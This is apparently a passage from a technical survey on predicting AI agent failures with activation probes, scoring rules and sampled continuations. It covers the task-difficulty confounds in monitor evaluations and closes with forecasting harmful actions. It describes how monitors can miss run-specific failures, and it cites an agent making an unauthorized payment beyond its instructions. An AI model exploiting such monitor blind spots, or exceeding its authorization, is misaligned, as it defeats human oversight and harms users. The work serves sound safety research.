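To continue a saved run, an evaluator can restore the environment exactly as it was saved or sample a new one consistent with what the agent has seen. If every continuation uses the restored environment, the failure rate estimates q(context, s), where s is everything outside the context that affects whether the run fails. If the evaluator draws a new s from P(s | context) for each continuation, the failure rate estimates q(context).

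In the database example, restored runs would fail at a rate near 0.05 or 0.90, depending on whether the database is live, while redrawn runs would fail at a rate near 0.22 from every saved point. A forecast of 0.22 would therefore pass the redrawn test but fail the restored one.

Among points with the same score, the two variances are related by

Var(q(context, s)) = Var(q(context)) + E[Var(q(context, s) | context)].

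The last term is the part of the spread that comes from facts outside the context. Suppose that, after the correction for noise, the true spread is 0.23 with restored environments and 0.10 with redrawn ones. The variances are 0.053 and 0.010, so about four-fifths of the variance comes from facts no forecaster could have learned from the context, and only the remaining 0.010 counts against the probe.

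The evaluator must redraw the environment for every continuation, because using one new environment for all 20 continuations from a point would measure the spread of q(context, s) again.

Molecular simulation has a simpler version of this problem. *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* defines the committor for a configuration of atomic positions. Each simulation starts with new velocities drawn from a distribution determined by physics. If the simulations reused the old velocities and followed deterministic equations of motion, every repetition would take the same path.

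No comparable law gives the distribution of servers, users and hidden tests behind a transcript. A benchmark's designer can still redraw some of them, for example by writing several hidden test suites that all fit the task description. A more general method is to generate many environments, replay the agent's recorded actions in each, and keep those that return the same outputs. But this quickly becomes wasteful as the transcript grows. If each of 30 outputs matches with probability 0.8, independently of the others, only about one environment in 800 is kept. For most agents, the practical choice will be to redraw a few facts that seem important and leave the rest unchanged.

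### Cost and actions that cannot be undone

The worked example takes 1,000 continuations for one value of the score. If each lasts another 25 steps, the evaluator must run 25,000 agent steps, and testing five scores would take 125,000. Peters and Trout (2006) describe a similar computational burden in chemistry, where each committor estimate takes about 100 trajectories and a histogram needs hundreds of estimates, or tens of thousands of trajectories in total. An evaluator who subtracts the sampling noise can use fewer continuations per point but will miss small spreads. All continuations from a point can also start from the same saved KV cache, so the model needs to process the earlier text only once.

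It may be impossible to restore the environment exactly. Restoring a virtual machine snapshot brings back deleted files, but it does not undo an email, a payment or a message that a colleague has already read. Web pages and outside services may also have changed since the original run. If the continuations can send emails, running twenty of them could send twenty emails.

Evaluators can replace outside services with simulated ones, but the evaluators are then measuring how the agent behaves in the simulation. A simulated customer may accept a mistake that a real one would notice, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently.

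This problem is smaller if the evaluator defines failure as requesting a harmful action. The harness can then intercept the request, record a failure and end the continuation without executing the action. The definition does not work if the harm depends on what happens afterwards, for example on whether a deleted volume had a backup. Harmless actions that affect the outside world still need to be simulated.

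### Evidence from ordinary logs

An evaluator can get some evidence about sufficiency without sampling new continuations. They can check every forecast made during a finished run against that run's outcome, and compare forecasts by how well they fit the outcomes of many runs.

Raghu and colleagues construct a score for this purpose. Let F_t be the forecast at step t that the run will succeed, so the correct value is 1 − q for the context at that step. Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the logarithmic version, the score for a run is

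Σ w_t [Y log F_t + (1−Y) log(1−F_t)],

with positive weights w_t that the evaluator fixes in advance. The weights they use by default fall steadily over the run. In a run of ten steps, the first forecast counts ten times as much as the last.

They prove that this score is strictly proper, meaning its expected value is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability at every step. Given the history up to a step, a wrong forecast lowers that step's expected score, and errors at different steps cannot cancel because all the weights are positive. The proof holds even though all the forecasts concern the same outcome and depend on one another.

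If an evaluator averages a forecaster's predictions and scores only the average, the forecaster can score better by exaggerating than by reporting truthfully. Suppose the correct probability of success is 0.5 at step 1 and moves to either 0.7 or 0.3 at step 2. A truthful forecaster's average is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the correct probability at step 2. A forecaster who reports 0.5 at step 1 and then 0.9 or 0.1 at step 2 has an average of 0.7 or 0.3, and so gets a better expected Brier score.

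AUROC has a different weakness in that it can miss poor calibration. On Tau2-Bench, recalibrating the confidence raised the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats (units of natural logarithm) but changed the AUROC by only 0.01. The recalibrated forecasts beat the constant forecast by only 0.008 nats. The gain from recalibration is large partly because the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 1.

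Runs that hit the step limit need separate treatment. Raghu and colleagues started with 500 runs on WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping tasks, and removed 192 that had ended in malformed output. Of the remaining 308, 145 reached the step limit without an outcome. These averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for completed runs, so leaving them out would probably remove many of the harder tasks. An exact score requires the probability that such a run would have succeeded with more time, which an evaluator can estimate by continuing the run. The researchers' simpler version counts all of these runs as failures, so the best forecast becomes the probability of succeeding within the limit. This version is exact if the evaluator defines success as finishing the task within the limit, as will often be the case for agents. Neither version is valid if a monitor stops runs because they look likely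 to fail.

A proper score shows which of two forecasts is better, but not how far the better one is from q. A Brier score of 0.21 may come from unavoidable chance or from a large spread in q, and distinguishing the two requires sampled continuations. Comparing scores can still show that a probe's output is not sufficient, because if adding a fact from the context reliably improves forecasts on new runs, the output was missing something relevant.

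For example, suppose a probe gives a score near 0.3 at one step in each of 400 logged runs. The agent has deleted a test in 100 of them, and 60% of these fail, compared with 20% of the others. The overall failure rate is 30%, so the probe looks calibrated. But the two groups' average failure probabilities differ by 0.4, which implies that the true probabilities have a standard deviation of at least 0.17. The method can only detect differences due to facts the evaluator thinks to check, so finding none does not show that the score is sufficient.

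Peters reports a similar change in chemistry, where early committor analysis relied on trial and error but researchers can now choose among thousands of candidate measurements by maximizing the likelihood of the simulated outcomes. The logarithm of this likelihood, divided by the number of outcomes, is the average logarithmic score.

### What a probe trained on outcomes learns

Most failure probes learn from one final outcome per run, not from repeated continuations. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove what such a probe learns under ideal conditions. In terms of failure, their Proposition 1 states that with unlimited data and no limits on the probe's form, the best output for activations h is

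p*(h) = E[outcome | h] = E[q(context) | h].

This equals q(context) only if q(context) is a function of h, a condition called representation sufficiency. The first equality holds because the training loss is strictly proper. The second holds because the model computes h from the context, so averaging outcomes over all contexts that share h gives the same result as averaging those contexts' failure probabilities.

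The proposition explains why good calibration is weak evidence of sufficiency. A perfectly trained probe is always calibrated on data like its training data, whatever its input leaves out. If h doesn't distinguish a run with q = 0.07 from one with q = 0.53, and both kinds are equally common, the ideal output for both is the average, 0.3. Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether their activations are sufficient, and they note that reading one token at two fixed layers can lose relevant information.

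Their experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each model produced 144,000 solutions, usually four per problem. The researchers divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For solutions with a wrong final answer, they sampled continuations from the start and from about every second step. These problems don't involve files, servers or users, so it hardly matters whether the environment is restored or redrawn.

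The researchers call a point recoverable if more than 10% of the continuations from it or from a later point in the same solution reach the right answer. They divide wrong solutions into three types:

- capability gaps, where no point is recoverable, not even the start;
- single-step failures, where the solution is recoverable at first, but not from some step onwards;
- near misses, where even the last tested point is recoverable.

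For the 8B model, these made up roughly 53%, 38% and 9% of wrong solutions. The name "single-step failure" can be misleading, because the success rate was usually already low just before the fatal step. In many of these solutions, the rate may therefore have declined gradually until it fell below 10%.

Their main probe, the confidence probe, was a small transformer. It read Qwen3's activations from layers 23 and 24 at one token per step and learned to predict whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, including sentence length and the frequency of phrases that signal checking or backtracking. The table gives the results at the last step of each solution. A wrong solution counts as missed if the probe put its probability of being correct at 0.5 or more.

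| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the confidence probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC of the text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Capability gaps missed | 72% | 80% |
| Single-step failures missed | 71% | 81% |
| Near misses missed | 49% | 47% |

The probe outperformed the text features by less than 0.05 AUROC, the minimum margin the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information in the activations beyond a text baseline. These AUROCs compare solutions to different problems, so they also reflect how hard the problems were. After the researchers removed the effects of difficulty, length and three other variables, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

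The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's solutions were correct, so a forecaster who always predicted an 83% chance of success would be calibrated but miss every wrong solution. The difference between the types of failure is more informative. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate reachable from the start, the 8B model's single-step failures were still about 12 percentage points more likely to be missed than its near misses. In the 4B model, the difference was only 4 points, below the 8 points they had chosen as the smallest meaningful effect.

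By definition, the success rate at the last tested point is above 10% for near misses and at most 10% for single-step failures. Apart from noise in these rates, a forecast that matched the true probabilities at that point would therefore always rank near misses as more likely to succeed. In the 8B model, the confidence probe instead gave single-step failures the higher score in 76% of pairs. This is strong evidence that the probe's output is far from q on these solutions, even though it is well calibrated overall.

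A second probe, trained partly on success rates from the sampled continuations, used the same activations and reversed the confidence probe's ordering. It scored single-step failures higher in only 40% of pairs for the 8B model and 36% for the 4B model, which is closer to the correct ordering but still far from it. The probes also differed in their attention patterns, step weights and training schedules, so the new labels may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, the result shows that probes can produce different orderings from the same activations.

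### Locating the fatal step

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether a probe can find the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. That step depends on what happens later as well as on q. Suppose the success rate is 5% now, but in one in twenty continuations the model finds a better approach that raises it to 50%. Whether the solution is already unrecoverable by their definition then depends on which continuation the model takes. Their Proposition 2 states that a probe can determine the best success rate still to come only if the text so far already fixes it. They did not measure how often this is the case, so the proposition does not explain the results.

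The median fatal step came about 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so the baseline was a rule that always picks a step at the same fraction of the solution's length. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal step. In the 4B model, a probe trained on the fatal steps located 46.3% of them, while the rule located 46.9%, and the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. This probe read completed solutions, so it had access to the later steps. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme, but the gain under another could have been due to chance. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on success rates, which located 42.9% of the fatal steps, while the rule located 50.3%.

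Technical problems limit what these results show about the activations. When the researchers extracted the activations, they padded the texts to equal length but did not shift the reading positions to match, so the probes read tokens up to 512 positions too early. For about half of the solutions, the vector labelled as the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions.

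The labels are also noisy, because they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations per point. One continuation per point used greedy decoding, and the rest were sampled randomly. In a set of eight, if the greedy continuation fails and each random sample succeeds with probability 0.2, all seven random samples fail 21% of the time, which makes the point look hopeless. The failure type differed between two collections of continuations, with different sample sizes, for 84 of the 815 solutions they shared. The researchers consider this noise the more important limit, and it may hide real information about the fatal step.

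The greedy continuation would also distort a committor test. If sampled continuations succeed with probability 0.1, a set of seven sampled continuations and one greedy one has an expected success rate of 0.09 when the greedy one fails and 0.21 when it succeeds. Two points with the same sampled probability would then appear to differ. To use the variance formula, an evaluator should sample all continuations independently with the agent's normal settings.

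### What a negative result establishes

If a probe's score fails the committor test, the score is not a sufficient state. The activation vectors may still contain the missing information in a form the probe could not use, or the probe may have had too little data. The activations may also have been read at the wrong positions.

Another experiment by Subhnil and colleagues shows how much the form of the activations can matter. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish problems with capability gaps from those with single-step failures, using activations from one wrong solution per problem. For the 8B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.65 on the ordinary hidden states, slightly below the 0.67 of the best baseline without activations. They then used transcoders, separately trained networks that turn the activations entering a feedforward block into a much longer list of features,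 most of them zero. The same type of classifier reached 0.72 on these features, even though a transcoder cannot add information to its input activations. The researchers suspect that part of the gain comes from having more features, but they did not test a random expansion of the same size.

The committor test needs many points with the same summary, but two different contexts almost never produce exactly the same activation vector. An evaluator therefore cannot run the test on the vectors to determine whether they contain enough information to predict failure. Grouping similar vectors does not help, because a small difference between two vectors may be what distinguishes a safe run from a failing one. If increasingly flexible probes, trained on many independent continuations, all stopped improving while still predicting much less accurately than a forecaster who reads the full transcript,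 that would be stronger evidence that the vectors lack necessary information. The vectors might still contain information that those probes cannot extract.

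## Task difficulty and run-specific signs of failure in probe results

Researchers usually evaluate a failure probe with a single AUROC over all the runs in a benchmark. Some probes score well on this measure after only one or two steps, but part of their accuracy may come from the difficulty of the task rather than the state of the particular run.

### Probes with high scores early in a run

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, recorded three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a request. Each combination of model and environment has 800 runs, with eight on each of 100 TextCraft tasks or four on each of 200 WebShop tasks. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression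 for each of the first six rounds, using the residual stream at the last token of the agent's action.

After one round of TextCraft, the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by round three, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance for the first two rounds. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the probes reached 0.82 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.76 for Qwen3-1.7B.

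For comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the agent's behaviour: the probability of its action tokens, context length, and the number of tokens generated and earlier error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round, and adding these features to the activations did not help. But apart from context length, these features contain little information about the task. A probe on activations can also use information from the task description, so its advantage may have little to do with how the run is going.

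The workshop paper *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an even higher figure, an AUROC of 0.989, for linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that predicted failure in ALFWorld three steps ahead. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 at every layer after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the activations. It averaged 0.99 on task types left out of the training data and fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two separately collected sets of runs.

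The point three steps before a failure may be late in the run. If many runs fail by reaching a step limit, the agent may have been stuck for a long time by that point, and q may already be close to 1. Removing the step number does not remove other signs that the agent is stuck.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes on activations from before the model had written anything could predict how likely it was to solve mathematics and programming problems. The difficulty they recovered was specific to the model and differed systematically from human judgments. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) instead trained separate probes at each step and found that successful and failed runs in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science tasks, began to diverge at step 3.

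None of these results shows that a probe can tell a failed run from a successful run of the same task. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of each training split, so a probe could not memorize which test tasks usually fail. It could still learn what hard tasks have in common, such as longer recipes, and this could raise the AUROC because they computed it over all tasks together. The abstract of *Goal-Drift Probes* reports no same-task comparison, and its probes could also identify the agent's task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. The failure probe's good results on new types of task make it less likely that it relies on recognizing particular types, but tasks within a type also differ in difficulty.

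If a probe reads activations before the model writes anything, it gives every run of a task the same score, because every run starts from the same prompt. Comparing its scores across runs of the same task is therefore uninformative.

### Same-task and cross-task pairs

AUROC is an average over all pairs of one failed and one successful run, with ties counting half. Some pairs come from the same task and the others from different tasks, so the overall score is a weighted sum:

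A_pooled = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross.

Here A_within is the average over same-task pairs, A_cross is the average over cross-task pairs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If task u has F_u failed and S_u successful runs, then

w = Σ F_u S_u / (Σ F_u × Σ S_u).

If a benchmark includes several models, each combination of model and task counts as a separate task in these formulas.

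Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from the Django web framework, each attempted ten times by the same agent. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs from the same task | 18 | ½ each, because the scores are tied |
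| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 1 each |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

The total is 9 + 81 = 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.50.

With only two tasks, same-task pairs make up 18% of the total, but in a real benchmark their share, w, is close to zero. If every task has the same number of runs, w is at most one divided by the number of tasks, because for a given overall failure rate the sum of F_u S_u is largest when all tasks fail equally often. In the first round, w is therefore at most 1% for the TextCraft runs of Ruan and colleagues and 0.5% for their WebShop runs. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would increase the TextCraft score by at most 0.005 through these pairs. In two of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs came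 from different tasks.

Run-specific information can also raise the score on cross-task pairs. If a probe detects that an agent has made a mistake, it will rank that run as more likely to fail than successful runs of other tasks. The pooled score therefore doesn't distinguish between information about task difficulty and run-specific signs of failure.

Task difficulty can also account for saved computation. Ruan and colleagues used their probes to stop runs early while keeping 90% of the successful ones, which saved up to 60% of the generated tokens. But in the Django example, an evaluator could stop every run of the harder task and still keep nine of the ten successes without knowing anything about the individual runs.

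Predictors that use no information from the run itself can match the published probes on real benchmarks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took 80,036 coding runs from three Llama-3 models and scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Bulut (2026) used the same method in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* on 192,315 mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and got an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt from which to calculate the score.

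These predictors need earlier attempts at the same task, which a probe on a new task does not have. They show that difficulty alone could produce a high pooled score. Determining whether it did so for a particular probe requires computing that probe's within-task score.

### Scores within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the coding runs of Silva and colleagues, which include ten attempts per task by each of two models on 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, took the vector at the last token the model had written, and trained linear probes at four of the 40 layers to predict the final outcome. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. After a correction for the number of tests, only one Qwen configuration, with an AUROC of 0.551, differed significantly from chance.

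Probes on the same activations could also identify the code repository, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and predict the length of the run, with an R² of up to 0.98. A classifier using only three length features beat the best activation probe for Laguna by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC, but its within-task score was 0.50. Length is therefore useful for predicting which tasks are hard, but not which attempts at a task will fail.

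An average of 0.513 does not rule out a small effect. The Laguna comparison used 142 tasks that had both failed and successful runs. With that many tasks, a true within-task AUROC of 0.554 would give a significant result about 80% of the time, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues consider values of about 0.554 or more ruled out but 0.53 still possible. This bound applies to linear probes that read one vector in the first ten turns. It does not cover Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers left out to save memory.

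The bound doesn't carry over to Ruan and colleagues' experiments. More than a third of their runs ended within two rounds, so the first action could already matter a lot, whereas a coding agent may spend its first ten turns reading files. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 in WebShop is also hard to explain by the task's wording alone, because the probe could already draw on that wording in round one. Something in the next two rounds made the outcome easier to predict, perhaps the agent's own choices or search results showing that no product fits the request. Such search results would probably turn up in other runs of the same task too. Ruan and colleagues have four runs per task, which is enough data to check this.

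Bulut tested an early-prediction result from mathematical reasoning on 128 problems, with 256 solutions to each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The published probe predicts from hidden states at the fourth token whether the answer will be correct. A reconstruction of it had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong solutions, the same probe's average within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

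Many solutions to a problem may begin with the same four tokens, in which case their activations up to that point are identical. Results at later tokens are therefore better evidence of whether run-specific information is missing.

After seeing the main results, Bulut ran a second analysis, which did find some run-specific signs of failure. Subtracting each problem's average vector before training removes most of what identifies the problem. A probe trained this way reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 afterwards. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of these probes reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 at token four. For two of those three problems, wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than correct ones. The model apparently sometimes answered without reasoning, and the activations differed from the first few tokens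 onward.

All of Bulut's probe data concern mathematics and come from one 7-billion-parameter model. The activations came from a compressed copy of that model, and the copy's most likely next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. Bulut thinks results may differ in larger models, or at points where a model has just written an intermediate answer. Bulut does not claim that activations lack information about individual attempts.

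### Difficulty as part of the failure probability

A forecaster is right to use task difficulty. If a coding agent fails on 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% at another, q starts at 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second. A summary that didn't capture this difference would not be sufficient for predicting failure. The pooled results of Ruan and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the last-token activation contains a substantial part of what determines q.

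In some benchmarks, task difficulty accounts for most of what a forecaster can predict about failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed 6,727 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. A predictor that used only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), while one that used only behavioural features of the complete run scored 0.211. Combining the two left the score at 0.103 and raised the pooled AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.923.

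The pooled results don't show whether activations also follow the changes in q after the first step. These changes matter when, for example, a monitor has to decide whether a usually reliable agent has just made a mistake. An evaluator who knows only the task's failure rate would give that run the same forecast before and after the mistake.

Bulut's results also suggest that a probe's scores can stop reflecting problem difulty as the solution gets longer. The pooled AUROC fell from 0.849 at the fourth token to 0.59 at token 16, and stayed close to 0.55 from token 32 onwards. The problem was still in the context, and the pass rate of the other attempts still predicted the outcomes of the same solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Bulut interprets the early score as an echo of the prompt that fades as the model writes.

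Here the probe clearly misses something the context contains. The model may still have been able to look up the facts about the problem in the keys and values of the prompt's tokens, even if those facts were no longer easy to read from the latest vector. But the confidence intervals are wide, since only 128 problems contribute to the pooled score, and a probe with more training data might still detect the problem's difficulty at later tokens. In the coding runs, information that identifies the repository was still easy to recover from the last token, so this fading may depend on the task or the model.

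### The highest within-task score a perfect forecast can reach

A within-task AUROC near 0.5 can mean that a probe misses the signs of failure, or that the runs' outcomes are still undecided and there is little to find. No probe can be expected to score higher than a forecaster who knows each run's failure probability q exactly. If two runs of the same task have failure probabilities q₁ > q₂, the probability that only the first fails is q₁(1 − q₂) and the probability that only the second fails is q₂(1 − q₁), a difference of q₁ − q₂.

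Let D be the average absolute difference in q between two randomly chosen runs, and m the task's failure rate. The probability that exactly one of the two runs fails is 2m(1 − m). Among such pairs, the forecaster's correct rankings therefore exceed the incorrect ones by a fraction D / (2m(1 − m)), which gives

highest within-task AUROC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m)).

For example, suppose half the runs have q = 0.4 and the other half have q = 0.6. The q values of two random runs differ by 0.2 half of the time and are equal otherwise, so D = 0.1. With m = 0.5, the highest possible score is 0.60, even for a perfect probe reading activations that contain all the relevant information.

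| Failure probabilities among runs of one task | Failure rate | Highest within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Half 0.45, half 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Half 0.40, half 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Half 0.10, half 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 90% at 0.02, 10% at 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The last row resembles the problems on which Bulut found strong early signals. One of them had 18 failures in 256 solutions (7%). When failures are rare, a small group of unusually risky runs contains most of them, so a forecaster who identifies this group gets a high AUROC. Getting the same score on a task where half the runs fail would require much larger differences in q.

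The limit also depends on when the forecaster makes the prediction. Before the first step, all runs of a task have the same context and the same q, so the limit is 0.5. When the runs are over, q is 0 or 1 and the limit is 1. In between, the limit cannot fall as long as the evaluator follows the same set of runs, because the expected value of q one step later equals q now. New information can therefore spread the values out but cannot, on average, bring them closer together.

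If the outcomes of Laguna's runs were still almost undecided after ten turns, a score of 0.513 could be close to the best possible. On a task that fails half the time, a limit of 0.554 corresponds to two equal groups of runs with failure probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.55. If those probabilities were already 0.2 and 0.8 by then, the limit would be 0.80, and the probes would have captured almost none of the available information.

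Either way, the early scores are far below what a monitor would need to be useful for stopping runs. In simulations with Laguna's runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs after five turns did better than a good allocation of attempts across tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. On a task where runs fail half the time, a forecaster could reach 0.84 after five turns only if the runs already differed in their chance of failure about as much as two equal-sized groups with failure probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84.

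### When signs of failure become informative

The agents' visible behaviour becomes more informative as runs get longer. In the Llama-3 coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on features such as message lengths, error messages and repetition. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Without this restriction, short runs would drop out and the later scores would describe a different set of runs from the earlier ones. For Laguna and Qwen, classifiers using behavioural features scored near chance in the first ten turns and reached 0.656 for complete runs.

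The increase is smaller or absent for stronger agents. After ten turns, the score was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model than either, the score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through twenty turns. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These per-model values are noisy because the benchmark averages only about 60 same-task pairs for each model.

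A weak agent may fail conspicuously, for example by repeating a command that does not work, while a stronger one may make a plausible edit that breaks something the hidden tests check. Because the models also differ in other ways, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the link with capability only as an association. That association is still a reason to be cautious about extending Ruan and colleagues' results from small agents to larger ones.

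*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied signs of uncertainty in agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters attempted 646 questions from three benchmarks, eight times each, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures, including perplexity and entropy, from the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote.

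Halfway through the runs, none of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete. At the final step, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Combining the signals in one classifier did not improve the early predictions.

Li and colleagues attribute the late rise partly to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. They found explicit switches in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, averaging 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it will soon abandon is weak evidence about its final answer. While an agent can still change direction, its probability of failure, q, may stay middling for a long time, which would limit even a perfect forecaster's score.

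They also checked whether difficulty could explain this, using the BrowseComp runs of one model, GLM-4.7. They divided the questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded, and measured the AUROC of stated confidence just before the last switch and five steps after it:

| Successful attempts out of eight | Before the last switch | Five steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
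| 3–5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6–8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rise appears within each group. But a monitor cannot identify the last switch until the run ends, and finding the halfway point also requires the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that choosing measurement points by final length can make a predictor look better than it is. One published method scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of observed behaviour.

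The wording of the confidence question may also matter. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to retrieve relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. They also tried two versions about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and found the same late rise.

Some information about failure was available before the agents' confidence reflected it. On BrowseComp, Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's transcript up to a given point and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. This comparison pools all questions, so the second model may have recognized hard questions as well as failing runs.

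Pooled scores again differ for coding tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the confidence that the three tested models stated halfway through had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes have more lasting effects when an agent changes files than when it only reads web pages. They also found fewer path switches on TerminalBench. But they report no within-task scores, so the higher scores could come from larger differences in difficulty among the tasks.

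Stated confidence is the model's answer to a question, and the token measures depend only on its next-token probabilities, so none of these signals is an activation. *Last Step Matters* does not test an activation probe, which might detect more than these signals do.

### Separating undecided runs from missed information

To learn whether a weak score is due to the run or the probe, an evaluator has to sample several continuations from each saved point. Bulut did this for mathematics with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, sampling four continuations with a limited number of tokens at various points in a solution. At 148 points, one to three of the four were correct, and Bulut sampled four more from each of these. In the end, 55 of them had three to five correct continuations out of eight.

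Bulut selected these points for their mixed results, so some could look undecided by chance. The second set of four continuations avoids this problem, and it was mixed at 58% of the points. That percentage still overstates how many points had close to even odds, since a point with a true success rate of 10% gives a mixed set about a third of the time. Still, many of these partial solutions seem to have had an intermediate chance of success, so a forecaster who knew q exactly would often be wrong about how they ended.

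The highest possible within-problem AUROC depends on how much q differs between attempts at the same problem. Bulut sampled continuations from only one attempt per model and problem, so this maximum cannot be determined from these continuations. A partial solution may also have a middling success rate only because the remaining work sometimes exceeds the token limit.

Evidence also suggests that probes miss information. Subhnil and colleagues, who likewise sampled continuations on mathematics problems, found that their main probe often ranked solutions in the opposite order to their success rates. Training can contribute to such misses. When most of the predictable variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, training on all runs together does little to teach a probe the weaker signs that distinguish runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a behavioural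 predictor on same-task pairs, but this raised its within-task AUROC to only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

Ruan et al. and Esfandyaridoulabi et al. both analysed recorded agent runs without sampling continuations from intermediate points, so their results could reflect either task difficulty or run-specific signs of failure. To distinguish these, an evaluator could choose 20 coding tasks that an agent fails about half the time, save ten runs of each after turn ten, and sample 20 continuations from every saved point. Restoring the saved environment for each continuation is right here because all runs of a task share the same hidden tests.

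This would take 4,000 continuations and could detect a standard deviation in q of roughly 0.06 among runs of the same task. If the true standard deviation were about 0.06, the highest possible within-task AUROC would be around 0.56, and the probes on the coding runs, which scored 0.51, would have missed little. If it were 0.3, the maximum would be around 0.80, and the same score would mean that the probes had missed most of the available signal.

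## Forecasting harmful actions from activations

An evaluator can forecast harm instead of task failure by keeping the same equations and changing what counts as failure. The failure set contains every run in which the agent has taken a harmful action, and the success set contains every run that has ended without one. Then q is the probability that the agent takes a harmful action before the run ends, whether or not it completes its task.

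A run can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes an unauthorized payment on an invoice the user asked it only to reconcile. The vendor and amount are correct, so a check of the accounts might find nothing wrong. Conversely, an agent that gives up on a bug has failed its task but usually harmed no one.

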